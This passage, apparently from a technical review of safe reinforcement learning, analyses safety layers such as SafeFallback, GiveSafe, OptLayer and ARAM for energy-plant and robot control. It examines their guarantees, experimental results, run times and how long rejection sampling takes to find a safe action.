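- a safe way to act from start to finish, with its safety value at every step;
- which states can follow each state and action, though not how likely they are;
- a set of features in which the transition probabilities and safety values are linear.

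The analysis also assumes that similar safe choices have similar rewards and consequences, and that the available choices satisfy a condition related to convexity.

The algorithm first follows the known safe behaviour to collect data. It then works backwards from the last step of an episode and permits an action only if a cautious estimate of its safety value is within the limit and every state that can follow is in the safe set for the next step. This is the same condition as in the induction proof, but with estimates instead of certain knowledge. If the list of possible next states omitted an unsafe one, the algorithm could permit an action that leads to it.

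LSVI-NEW satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode with probability 1 − p, where the designer chooses p. This is a chance constraint on the whole run, although the paper's title uses the words "hard constraints". The algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses relative to the best safe policy, grows with the square root of the number of episodes and also depends on the safety margin of the known behaviour. Shi and colleagues prove that, given enough episodes, every safe algorithm has a regret of at least H/(24Δ²), where H is the number of steps in an episode and Δ is essentially that margin. If the margin is ten times smaller, this minimum is a hundred times larger.

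A designer who knows neither the constraint function nor its form may still have a fallback policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lets the agent explore only while it can still switch to a safe policy supplied in advance. As in the braking example, the agent must switch before it is too late, and the method uses uncertainty about the system to estimate the last moment at which switching still works.

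A fallback alone does not show where exploring is safe. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either do nothing, which is always safe, or follow an existing policy, which could be disastrous in unfamiliar situations. They assume a limit on how fast the reward can fall as situations become less familiar. If the policy earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it earns at least 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 but could earn −19 at a distance of 10. The agent therefore experiments only close to what it knows. Liaw and Plaut prove that this caution is necessary, since an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn when to act without risking disaster. Their agent can still make small mistakes,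 so the result suits problems in which only large losses are unacceptable.

Knowledge can also come from a person during training. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent consult a mentor and show that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn, the agent can ask less and less often and still approach the mentor's performance.

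### Can a learned critic replace the knowledge?

Many methods learn the safety information along with the policy by training a critic, a function that predicts future costs from experience, and using it in place of a verified check. Li and colleagues learn V this way. They write that restricting actions with the learned version is "not by itself an oracle safety guarantee" and test the trained policy in experiments instead. The induction fails because a learned critic may accept an unsafe action.

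*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) works out how much a critic's errors matter. Its method, ProSh, gives the agent a budget for the expected cost it may still incur. The critic estimates the lowest possible future cost after each action. If the agent's proposed mix of actions would exceed the budget on average, the safety layer adds just enough of the safest action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, to meet the budget. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 4, the proposal would cost 6 and the safest action would cost 1. The layer then chooses the safest action with probability (6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4, and the expected cost is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. A formula gives this probability, so ProSh needs no run-time solver.

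If the starting budget is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost, the expected total cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ here is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.1, the second term is 20. The budget was 10 in four of the six test tasks and 5 in the other two. To keep the excess down to 1, the error would have to stay below 0.005 everywhere. An agent that is still learning cannot measure Δ, because that would require the true costs, and early in training the error may be large.

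In the experiments, ProSh stayed within its budget throughout training on two tasks where simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. On two tasks where robots had to circle inside a boundary, it stayed within budget after a short initial period. On the last two, where robots had to reach a goal among hazards, it stayed within budget on average but not reliably. These are good results for a method that starts without a model, but a budget for expected cost is still a soft constraint.

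Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to produce a finished policy with zero cost. Each update may change the policy only slightly and must achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within that limit. The share was 75% in the main experiments, which left some freedom to improve the reward. They prove that an idealised version approaches zero cost if the problem is finite and a zero-cost policy exists. The proof covers the limit of infinitely many exact updates, whereas the practical algorithm estimates each update from a finite number of trials.

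After 20 million training steps, the share of episodes without any violation varied greatly between tasks. The table compares SB-TRPO with C-TRPO, an earlier method that gives safety more weight:

| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without violation | SB-TRPO: average reward | C-TRPO: episodes without violation | C-TRPO: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 4.2 |
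| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 97% | 0.56 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 49 | 97% | −18 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.43 | 83% | −1.7 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.53 | 88% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 2.4 | 88% | −2.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 2.1 | 89% | −2.1 |

Even the 100% for SB-TRPO in the first row is rounded, since its average cost there was 0.00028. C-TRPO was safer in the four hardest tasks, but its negative rewards show that it was not doing them, and it still had violations in 11% to 17% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods they tested, and they recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

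## How do SafeFallback and GiveSafe enforce constraints by checking alone, and did they work?

SafeFallback and GiveSafe, the two methods of Ceusters and colleagues, check every action the agent proposes against constraint functions that the designer supplies, without relying on a learned critic. If the action satisfies the constraints, they send it to the plant unchanged. If it doesn't, SafeFallback sends an action from a fallback policy instead, whereas GiveSafe makes the agent propose again until an action passes.

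The layer also affects what the agent learns. Many learning algorithms store past steps as records (s, a, r, s′, d) and train the policy on batches of them. Each record contains the state, action, reward, next state and a flag d that shows whether the episode has ended. Both methods add records about rejected actions, so the agent learns to avoid these actions even though the plant never carries them out.

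### SafeFallback, line by line

The designer supplies the constraint functions and a fallback policy, which gives a safe action for each state. At every step:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The layer evaluates the constraint functions on s and a.
3. If the check passes, the layer keeps a. If it fails, the layer takes the action that the fallback policy gives for s.
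4. The layer sends the resulting action, a_safe, to the plant and observes r, s′ and d.
5. The agent stores the record (s, a_safe, r, s′, d).
6. If the layer replaced the proposal, the agent also stores (s, a, r − c, s′, d), where c is a fixed penalty.
7. If the episode has ended, the simulation starts again.

The record in step 6 pairs the rejected action a with the consequences of the fallback action. It correctly describes the plant and the layer together, because proposing a did lead to s′, but it contains no information about what a would have done to the plant.

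The fallback policy in the experiment was a priority rule that prefers the CHP unit:

- If demand is below 0.5 MW, the CHP unit is off and the boiler supplies everything.
- If demand is at least 0.5 MW but below 1.0 MW, the CHP unit supplies everything.
- If demand is 1.0 MW or more, the CHP unit runs at 1.0 MW and the boiler supplies the rest.

In the heating example, demand is 1.2 MW and the agent proposes 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit. This proposal fails the check, so the rule sets the CHP unit to 1.0 MW and the boiler to 0.2 MW, which meets demand exactly. The agent stores these settings with the reward r that they earned, and the rejected settings with r − 1, since c was 1 in the experiment.

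Finding the replacement took two comparisons and a subtraction. But the fallback action is 1.32 MW from the proposal, almost twice as far as the closest safe action, which is 0.69 MW away. The rule ignores the proposal when choosing a replacement. If the agent had proposed 0.9 MW from the boiler and 0.5 MW from the CHP unit, missing the permitted band by only 0.02 MW, the rule would still have sent 0.2 and 1.0 MW.

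The rule fails at a demand of 0.15 MW. It switches the CHP unit off and requests 0.15 MW from the boiler, below the boiler's minimum of 0.2 MW. Supply is 0.15 MW too low if the boiler is off and 0.05 MW too high if it runs at its minimum. The band allows a difference of only 0.0225 MW, so neither unit has an admissible setting. SafeFallback has no second check, so it sends the rule's command anyway, and the constraint is violated however the boiler responds.

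A layer that also checked the fallback action could not prevent this violation, but it could raise an alarm. The full simulated plant also had a hot-water store, which could have supplied 0.15 MW by itself if it held enough heat. The rule would miss this safe action because it doesn't use the store.

The rule also makes a mistake when demand is just above 1.0 MW. At 1.1 MW, it runs the CHP unit at 1.0 MW and sets the boiler to 0.1 MW, which is below the boiler's minimum. Running the CHP unit at 0.9 MW and the boiler at 0.2 MW would match demand exactly. At this demand, supply stays within the 15% band whether the boiler stays off or runs at its minimum, but at 1.19 MW it does so only if the boiler runs. Since the rule depends on demand alone, an engineer could find these mistakes before training by running the safety check on the rule's output at every possible demand.

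### GiveSafe, line by line

GiveSafe needs the constraint functions but no fallback policy. At every step:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. The layer evaluates the constraint functions on s and a. If the check passes, it goes to step 5.
3. If the check fails, the agent stores the record (s, a, c, s, d), in which c takes the place of the reward.
4. The agent proposes a new action in the same state, and the layer returns to step 2.
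5. The layer sends the action to the plant, and the agent stores an ordinary record with the observed reward and next state.

The record in step 3 has s as both the state and the next state because the plant has not changed state. Ceusters and colleagues describe the stored reward as r − c, but their pseudo-code stores c alone. Only the pseudo-code is consistent with their settings. The plant never carries out a rejected action, so there is no r. They also set c to −50, so subtracting it would turn the penalty into a bonus.

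The penalty fell to −40 if the rejected proposal would have run the CHP unit above a threshold of 0.5. This steers the agent towards the CHP unit, as SafeFallback's priority rule does, so GiveSafe also used some expert advice. The trained agent's average reward was about −7.6 per step, if the reported objective is the sum over the 672 steps of the evaluation week. GiveSafe's penalty for one rejected proposal was therefore five to seven times the loss in an ordinary step. SafeFallback's penalty of 1 was only about a seventh of that loss.

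Suppose the agent in the heating example follows its failed proposal with 0.6 MW from the boiler and 0.9 MW from the CHP unit. The total of 1.5 MW is still 0.12 MW above the band. The agent's third proposal, 0.4 and 0.7 MW, totals 1.1 MW and passes. The plant receives only this third action, but the agent's memory stores all three proposals, the first two with a penalty.

GiveSafe sets no limit on the number of attempts. At a demand of 0.15 MW in the two-unit plant, every proposal fails, so GiveSafe keeps looping and never sends an action. In this case, SafeFallback would send an action that breaks the constraint. A real plant cannot wait indefinitely, so it would have to keep its last settings or use a default, which would be an unchecked fallback policy.

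The loop can also run forever when safe actions exist. The experiment used TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a neural network to give a single action for each state. If that action fails the check and the network no longer changes, the agent will propose it again every time. GiveSafe therefore relies on random noise or continued learning to produce a different proposal. During training, Ceusters and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.791 on a scale from −1 to 1, more than four times the 0.183 they used for SafeFallback. With noise, the number of attempts depends on the share of actions that pass the check.

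### The 2022 experiment

In the full simulated plant, the heat pump could supply 0.25 to 1.0 MW of heat. The hot-water store held 3.5 MWh and could take in or release heat at up to 0.5 MW. The battery held 2.0 MWh, and the plant bought electricity at prices set a day ahead. The simulation had 2,548 equations, according to *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that used the same simulator.

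Each method had five training runs of 525,150 fifteen-minute steps, which repeated one simulated year of data about 15 times. Besides the single-action network, TD3 trains two critics that predict future reward. It uses the lower prediction because a single critic tends to overestimate the reward.

The safety layer predicted heat with its random forests rather than the simulator's equations. On data held back from training, the forests' average errors ranged from 4.3 kW for the CHP unit to 12.9 kW for the hot-water store.

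Ceusters and colleagues compared both methods with an agent without a safety layer and with OptLayer, which projects a failed proposal onto the closest safe action. They tested every method on a separate week, once with untrained agents that acted at random and once after training. The objective combines energy costs with the gap between heat supply and demand, and values closer to zero are better. They reported this gap as the constraint tolerance, with an intended limit of 15%.

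| Safety layer | Agent | Objective value | Relative performance | Constraint tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | −14,223 | 35.5% | 146.0% |
| None | Trained | −5,043 | 100.0% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | Random | −6,481 | 77.8% | 15.6% |
| OptLayer | Trained | −4,850 | 104.0% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | Random | −5,331 | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| SafeFallback | Trained | −4,899 | 102.9% | 10.1% |
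| GiveSafe | Random | −6,089 | 82.8% | 15.0% |
| GiveSafe | Trained | −5,137 | 98.2% | 10.0% |

Relative performance is the objective of the trained agent without a layer divided by the method's objective, so 102.9% means the method's loss is about 3% smaller. All values are averages over the five runs.

The safety layers made a large difference at the start of training. Without one, the random agent mostly produced far too much heat, because the units can together supply much more than the plant needs. The agent without a layer needed about 85,000 steps, or almost two and a half simulated years, to reach SafeFallback's starting level. Even after training, it left a gap of 21.0%, mostly because it produced too little heat.

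SafeFallback's strong start came from its priority rule, which ran the plant most of the time because most random proposals failed the check. In the follow-up, Ceusters and colleagues tested the rule without an agent, and it scored −5,228. This was slightly better than SafeFallback with a random agent, because the random proposals that passed were safe but expensive. The trained agent's loss was about 6% smaller than the loss from the rule alone. This difference shows what learning contributed better than a comparison with an agent without a safety layer does.

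Part of the 6% came from supplying less heat. The trained SafeFallback agent had a tolerance of 10.1%, compared with 6.3% for the rule alone. Ceusters and colleagues found that it still produced too little heat, though within the limit they had set. Heat costs money and the penalty for a small shortfall is mild, so a cost-minimising agent has a reason to underheat the building within the 15% gap that the constraint allows.

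GiveSafe had no fallback rule and started with a lower score than SafeFallback. It still started ahead of OptLayer, because random actions scored worse after OptLayer's projection than when GiveSafe accepted only the safe ones. Ceusters and colleagues explain that projection nearly always gave every unit some share of the heat, which is expensive in this plant. However, OptLayer learned faster and overtook GiveSafe after about six simulated months and SafeFallback after about ten. Of the methods with a constraint layer, only GiveSafe performed worse after training than the agent without one.

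The small differences between trained agents are not firm evidence. In the follow-up, which used ten years of training instead of fifteen, the objective changed from −5,043 to −5,080 for the agent without a layer and from −4,899 to −4,943 for SafeFallback. These changes are about as large as the 1% gap between SafeFallback and OptLayer in the table. SafeFallback's advantage over the agent without a layer is more credible because it was just under 3% both times.

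The learning settings differed as well. Ceusters and colleagues tuned them separately for SafeFallback and GiveSafe but ran OptLayer with SafeFallback's settings. OptLayer still achieved the best final objective. The discount factor was 0.7 for SafeFallback and OptLayer, 0.9 for the agent without a layer and 0.95 for GiveSafe. With a factor of 0.7, a reward four hours ahead has a weight of 0.3%, compared with 19% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95.

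Such a low discount factor gives the agent almost no reason to store energy for later. In the follow-up, Ceusters and colleagues report that agents with this setting failed to charge the battery when electricity was cheap and discharge it when electricity was expensive. They propose changing the state and the reward, but the discount factor is probably part of the cause. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a far-sighted agent could gain when using SafeFallback.

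### Run times

Avoiding a solver should save computing time, and for SafeFallback it did. The times below are for one fifteen-minute step on an Intel i5 computer, after any training had finished, and include the time to simulate the plant.

| Safety layer | Random agent: mean | Random agent: maximum | Trained agent: mean | Trained agent: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 s | 0.120 s | 0.041 s | 0.100 s |
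| SafeFallback | 0.044 s | 0.142 s | 0.058 s | 0.250 s |
| OptLayer | 0.231 s | 6.395 s | 0.069 s | 0.398 s |
| GiveSafe | 2.272 s | 52.390 s | 0.060 s | 2.661 s |

With a random agent, SafeFallback added 0.004 seconds to the average step, OptLayer added 0.191 and GiveSafe added 2.232. GiveSafe was meant to avoid a solver like OptLayer's, but it added almost twelve times as much time because a random agent needs many checks before one passes, even though each check is quick. A simulated year of random actions took about 26 minutes with SafeFallback, two and a quarter hours with OptLayer and 22 hours with GiveSafe.

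After training, the three methods' mean step times were nearly equal because the agents seldom proposed unsafe actions. GiveSafe's slowest step still took 2.661 seconds, almost seven times as long as OptLayer's. With learning updates included, the mean was 0.076 seconds for SafeFallback, 0.122 for OptLayer and 2.229 for GiveSafe.

Even 52.39 seconds is only 6% of the plant's fifteen-minute interval, so Ceusters and colleagues could have used any of the methods.

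Once an agent proposes mostly safe actions, a layer that checks each action first can skip most of the optimisation. In 2022 the solver ran only when a proposal failed the check, and the trained OptLayer agent took 0.069 seconds per step. In the follow-up it took 0.291 seconds. Even its fastest step took 0.211 seconds, so the solver seems to have run at every step. Ceusters and colleagues had also made the equations more complicated, which probably explains part of the increase.

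### Did the experiment show a hard guarantee?

SafeFallback guarantees safety whatever the learned policy proposes, provided that the check never passes an unsafe action and the fallback policy has a safe action for every state. In the simulated plant, checking one step at a time was enough because the units could switch freely and the rule did not depend on the store. GiveSafe also never sends an action that fails the check, but it is guaranteed to produce an action only if its loop ends.

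The experiment used a weaker constraint than the plant needed. Heat supply should equal demand, but a method that only checks proposals would reject nearly all of them if the two had to match exactly. Ceusters and colleagues therefore allowed a gap of up to 15% of total demand in the evaluation period. They acknowledge that this is relatively high and explain that they chose it to limit computation.

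The stated definition, 15% of the week's total demand, cannot literally be the limit on each step. If demand averaged 1 MW, the week's total would be 168 MWh, and 15% of that is about 25 MWh. All the heat sources together can deliver only about 1.1 MWh in a fifteen-minute step, so no action could fail the check. Random agents failed it constantly, so the actual limit must have been much smaller, presumably 15% of average or current demand.

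The reported tolerance has a similar problem. It appears to be a total over the whole week, not the largest gap at any step. The follow-up repeats two of the 2022 values, 146.0% for the random agent without a layer and 7.0% for SafeFallback with a random agent, and labels them as a normalised sum over all evaluation steps. Ceusters and colleagues write that SafeFallback and GiveSafe never exceeded a tolerance of 15%, "proving the hard-constraint satisfaction during training".

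The other measure in the follow-up, the mean absolute gap as a share of the range of demand, supports this reading. In every row of Ceusters and colleagues' results, the normalised sum is between 2.5 and 2.8 times that share. The two measures therefore seem to describe the same average gap on different scales, and a tolerance of 10% means that the gap averaged about a tenth of average demand.

An average can hide severe violations. Suppose demand is a constant 1.2 MW. If supply misses it by 0.12 MW at every step, the tolerance is 10% and supply stays within the band all week. The tolerance is also 10% for a week in which supply matches demand except for 67 steps (almost 17 hours) without any heat. Only the first week satisfies the hard constraint. Averaging over five runs hides even more, since four good runs can mask a bad one.

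GiveSafe's result with a random agent suggests that violations did occur. Its tolerance, the average gap between supply and demand, was 15.0%, although every action had passed a check with a 15% limit. If the limit was 15% of average or current demand, supply must have been at the limit at practically every step or beyond it at some. Random actions that pass the check should be spread across the allowed range, with an average gap of roughly half the limit, so many steps probably exceeded 15%.

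The probable reason is that the check uses predicted heat, and the plant delivers a different amount. The priority rule's target is a gap of zero, but its tolerance in the follow-up was 6.3%. Ceusters and colleagues attribute about 5 percentage points of the gap in their results to the simulator, which lacks the low-level controllers that would keep each unit at its set point. A real plant with such controllers might do better, but in this simulator an action with a predicted gap of 14% could easily end up outside the band.

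The published results also don't count violations during training. The first and last points of the training curves match the values in the results table, so the curves appear to show test weeks run at intervals during training. They don't include the exploratory actions, for which a hard guarantee matters most. A direct test would report the largest gap at any training step and the number of steps above the limit, ideally for both the predicted heat and the heat the plant delivered.

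The evidence shows that both methods greatly reduced the average imbalance from the first step, before the agent had learned. It also supports a conditional guarantee that no action predicted to violate a constraint reaches the plant, unless it comes from a fallback that isn't checked. It doesn't establish that heat supply stayed within 15% of demand at every step.

### Was the comparison with OptLayer fair?

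OptLayer with a random agent had a tolerance of 15.6%, the only safety layer result above 15%. Ceusters and colleagues attribute this to its constraint models, which were simpler linear formulas because the solver could not use the random forests. Checking has an advantage here, but the methods differed in their constraint models as well as in how they corrected actions.

To see how much the models mattered, Ceusters and colleagues gave SafeFallback the linear formulas for the heat pump and the hot-water store. With a random agent, its tolerance rose only from 7.0% to 7.6% and its objective fell from −5,331 to −5,431. The small change is not surprising, because the priority rule chose most of the actions and used neither unit. The result is weak evidence of how GiveSafe would have performed with the same formulas.

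The follow-up gave OptLayer better models, with nonlinear functions for the heat pump and the store, and required supply to equal demand exactly rather than fall within a band. With a random agent, OptLayer's tolerance fell to 8.0% and its objective improved from −6,481 to −5,900, better than GiveSafe's −6,089 in 2022. After training, OptLayer had a tolerance of 6.1%, compared with 9.9% for SafeFallback, and still had a slightly better objective.

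The solver therefore did better on both measures once it had adequate models. Ceusters and colleagues attribute SafeFallback's larger gap to its inability to handle equality constraints, which forces the designer to allow a tolerance band that the agent then uses. SafeFallback was still faster, averaging 0.061 seconds per step with a trained agent, compared with OptLayer's 0.291. It also still performed better at the start of training, when a random agent using it scored −5,331.

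### Replications and later uses

Ceusters and colleagues changed their claims between versions. In the abstract of the first version, posted in July 2022, they mentioned neither OptLayer nor the absence of a solver. By September they had added both, along with a guarantee for "any policy", including random and offline-trained ones. In the abstract of the journal version, published in *Energy and AI* in April 2023, they promised hard constraints during training and deployment of the near-optimal policy. They still cited the random agents as evidence that the methods work beyond reinforcement learning.

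Nobody appears to have independently replicated the 2022 experiment. The follow-up has the same lead author and uses the same simulator. Its results for SafeFallback with a random agent are identical to the 2022 results, so they probably come from the same runs. The follow-up did rerun the trained SafeFallback agent, with similar results. That agent learned slowly, and agents using the other safety layers overtook it after about 5,000 steps, less than two simulated months. The group's next method combined the fallback with a solver, and *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested that version on hardware.

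Overruling an agent with a backup rule is an older idea than SafeFallback. Ceusters and colleagues cite a 2018 battery scheduler for homes by Mbuwir and colleagues, which used a backup policy when the agent's action would have broken a constraint. Other groups have since built similar layers, which show that the approach is practical but do not test SafeFallback.

*Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (Fonseca, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor for neighbourhoods that share renewable energy. It checks each command before it reaches a battery or car charger and can switch to rule-based control. In simulations with data from four real residential buildings, the system cut the average daily peak by 9% and energy costs by 5%, but these figures don't measure whether it met its constraints. The supervisor also responds to faults, such as a car not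 charging as expected, but only after they have begun. This can limit damage but does not enforce a hard constraint.

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for checking and replacing actions. The researchers simulated a village power system with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators, using a year of real demand and wind data. They divided the constraints among several small safety layers, each responsible for one device or group of devices. Each layer has a simulator of its part of the system, checks the action it receives and corrects it if necessary.

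The agent used 24% less fuel without extra battery wear and satisfied every constraint. An agent trained without these layers, but with penalties for violations, had fewer violations than before and used more fuel than the agent with them. The guarantee assumes that the simulators are accurate and every layer is correct. In the experiment, the simulators received the exact state of each device, which Nekoei and colleagues consider realistic because precise sensors exist for this equipment.

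Ceusters and colleagues consider a simple fallback policy commonly available or relatively easy to construct, but Nekoei and colleagues warn that designing one can be "tedious and error-prone". The priority rule supports the warning. It controls only two units and depends only on demand, yet it assigns the boiler an impossible setting whenever demand is between 0 and 0.2 MW or between 1.0 and 1.2 MW.

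## How long does it take to find a safe action by repeated sampling?

Rejection sampling draws actions from the policy until one passes the safety check. How long this takes depends mainly on p, the probability that a single draw passes.

### The cost of drawing until something passes

Suppose the draws are independent and the state stays the same between them. The layer always makes a first draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and the search starts again. The mean number of draws m therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, so m = 1/p. The probability that the first k draws all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls quickly as k grows. If p is less than 1, this probability never reaches zero, so no finite number of draws is certain to be enough.

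In the heating example, demand is 1.2 MW and supply must lie between 1.02 and 1.38 MW. If we ignore the minimum outputs, the layer draws the boiler setting uniformly from 0 to 2.0 MW and the CHP setting uniformly from 0 to 1.0 MW. For any CHP setting, the safe boiler settings span 0.36 MW of the 2.0 MW range, so p = 0.18. The minimum outputs make little difference, since p is still 0.18 when both units are on and the layer draws from their permitted ranges.

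| Constraint | p | Mean draws | Draws for 99% certainty | Chance that 100 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat within 15% of demand | 0.18 | 5.6 | 24 | About 2 in a billion |
| Heat within 1% of demand | 0.012 | 83 | 382 | 30% |
| Ten independent conditions, each with probability ½ | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 4,714 | 91% |
| Heat exactly equal to demand | 0 | Never passes | Never passes | 100% |

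With the 15% band, the lack of a firm limit on the number of draws hardly matters. About six of the 672 steps in a week would need more than 24 draws, but allowing up to 56 draws per step would be enough for the whole week with 99% probability. More draws do not help with an exact equality, because the probability p of drawing a safe action is zero.

The third row shows the effect of dimension. Each further condition halves p, so twenty conditions would need more than a million draws on average. If every condition concerns a different setting, the layer can avoid this by redrawing only the settings that failed. Each setting then takes two draws on average, so ten settings take 20. This doesn't work when one condition depends on several settings, as the heat balance does.

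A policy seldom draws uniformly, so p also depends on where the policy concentrates its proposals. Suppose its proposals centre on 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 MW on each. About one draw in 1,760 then falls within the band. If the proposals centre on a total of 1.2 MW instead, with the same noise, p is 0.48 and finding a safe action takes 2.1 draws on average. Reducing the noise moves p towards 1 if the proposals centre inside the band and towards 0 if they centre outside it.

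Finding a safe action by sampling from an untrained policy can therefore be very slow, which is why GiveSafe added over two seconds to a random agent's average step in the experiment by Ceusters and colleagues.

### ARAM: training the policy to pass

*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) presents ARAM, a method that combines rejection sampling with a way to raise p during training.

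Its first part is the acceptance-rejection method, a standard technique for drawing from one probability distribution using another. The designer chooses a target distribution π† that gives unsafe actions zero probability, and a constant M large enough that Mπ(a) ≥ π†(a) for every action a, where π is the agent's policy. The layer draws an action from π and checks whether it is safe. It accepts a safe action with probability π†(a)/(Mπ(a)). If the action is unsafe or is not accepted, the layer draws again.

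The simplest target is the policy itself, restricted to the feasible action set and rescaled. M is then 1/p, the layer accepts every safe action, and the procedure is the same loop as in GiveSafe. This target preserves the relative probabilities of safe actions, so if one is twice as likely as another under the policy, it is also twice as likely in the layer's output. Krasowski and colleagues describe a form of action replacement that instead draws uniformly from the verified safe actions, which discards those relative probabilities.

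The second part changes the decision problem the agent learns from. Safe actions keep their usual rewards and consequences, but an unsafe action leads back to the same state, earns no reward and incurs a fixed penalty K. The agent maximises a weighted sum of rewards and penalties, with weights λᵣ and λ꜀ respectively. These self-loops have the same form as the records GiveSafe stores for rejected proposals.

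Hung and colleagues prove that the loops leave the optimal policies unchanged. Suppose an optimal policy chose an unsafe action in some state. The agent would return to that state and choose the same action forever, for a total of −λ꜀K/(1 − γ). If only the first choice were replaced with a safe action, the agent would receive a reward of at least zero and no penalty then. At worst, it would receive a penalty at every later step, for a total of −γλ꜀K/(1 − γ). The new total is higher by at least λ꜀K, so the original policy was not optimal.

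The proof requires a safe action in every state, a nonzero penalty weight and rewards that are never negative. Hung and colleagues meet the last condition by rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, the result can fail. A trained agent in the full heating plant lost about 7.6 per step, so with a penalty of 1, an agent would lose less by proposing unsafe actions forever than by running the plant.

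The proposition also doesn't cover how quickly training raises p. Too small a penalty weight has little effect on the policy, and too large a weight makes it overcautious. ARAM therefore trains one policy for all weights by drawing them at random during training and giving them to the policy network as an input. Hung and colleagues tested the policy with a weight of 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on penalties. On two robot tasks, separate agents with fixed weights did not achieve both high reward and a high share of safe proposals.

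ARAM stores accepted and rejected actions in two separate replay buffers, from which the learner draws its training examples. At p = 0.012, the agent would collect about 82 rejected actions for each accepted one, so rejected actions would fill nearly all of a single buffer. With two buffers, the designer can choose the proportion of each used in training. Hung and colleagues started with a ratio of 0.2 for rejected actions and multiplied it by 0.9 every 10,000 steps.

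ARAM was tested on eight tasks. Five involved simulated robots with limits on torque or power. In NSFnet, the agent divided nine data flows among routes that shared eight links of limited capacity. In the two bike-sharing tasks, it allocated 90 bikes among three stations (BSS3z) and 150 bikes among five (BSS5z). No station could hold more than 40 bikes, and the total had to be within five of the target.

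The table gives the share of safe actions among 100 draws from the trained policy at each test step. NFWPO is an earlier method that solves several quadratic programs at every training update, and SPre+ projects actions that fail.

| Task | Safe draws: ARAM | Safe draws: NFWPO | Safe draws: SPre+ | Time for a million actions: ARAM | Time for a million actions: NFWPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.29 | – | – |
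| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 62 s | 89 s |
| Reacher | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 45 s | 67 s |
| NSFnet | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.04 | – | – |
| HopperVel | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 64 s | 83 s |
| HalfCheetah | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 57 s | 180 s |
| BSS5z | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.31 | – | – |
| BSS3z | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.28 | – | – |

ARAM earned higher rewards than NFWPO with less computation, but it did not propose safe actions more reliably. On most tasks it solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than the other methods, and in the four timed tasks it needed 45 to 64 microseconds per action.

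Like the heating plant, the bike-sharing tasks limit each unit and require the total to stay within a band. If the layer drew a number between 0 and 40 bikes uniformly for each station, the probability p that a draw is safe would be 0.071 with three stations and 0.026 with five, so it would need an average of 14 and 39 draws respectively. A trained policy with p = 0.72 in every state would need an average of 1.4 draws.

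But 0.72 is an average over states, and the difficult states account for most of the search time. If p were 0.8 in nine states out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth, the average would still be 0.72, but the layer would need an average of about 11 draws across all states and 100 in the difficult ones.

ARAM also uses a solver. In the tests, Hung and colleagues added a projection step to every method, including their own, to correct actions that still violated the constraints. The projection solves a quadratic program and guarantees that each action complies, but sampling makes it rarely necessary. For the heating plant, the projection would again be a mixed-integer problem.

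*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) argues that ARAM needs a fairly stable feasible set and does not suit limits on how far a setting may change between steps. Such limits move the feasible set at every step and can make it very small. If each of six joints may move to only a tenth of its range, one uniform draw in a million passes. A policy that takes its previous action as input could learn to centre its proposals in the feasible set, so the objection is strongest for policies without that information.

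### Searching for the edge of the safe actions

Random sampling does not use the locations of failed draws to choose the next one. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Weiye Zhao, Tairan He and colleagues, presents an algorithm (ISSA) that starts from the rejected proposal and searches outwards for the edge of the feasible set. ISSA needs a simulator that predicts the next state for any state and action, but it does not need the simulator's equations.

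The safety check uses an index that combines distance and speed. In the form that the experiments used, it is

φ = σ + d_min − d + k × closing speed,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest acceptable distance, σ is a margin and k is a constant. An action passes if the simulator predicts that φ will be zero or less at the next step. If φ is already positive, it must at least not rise.

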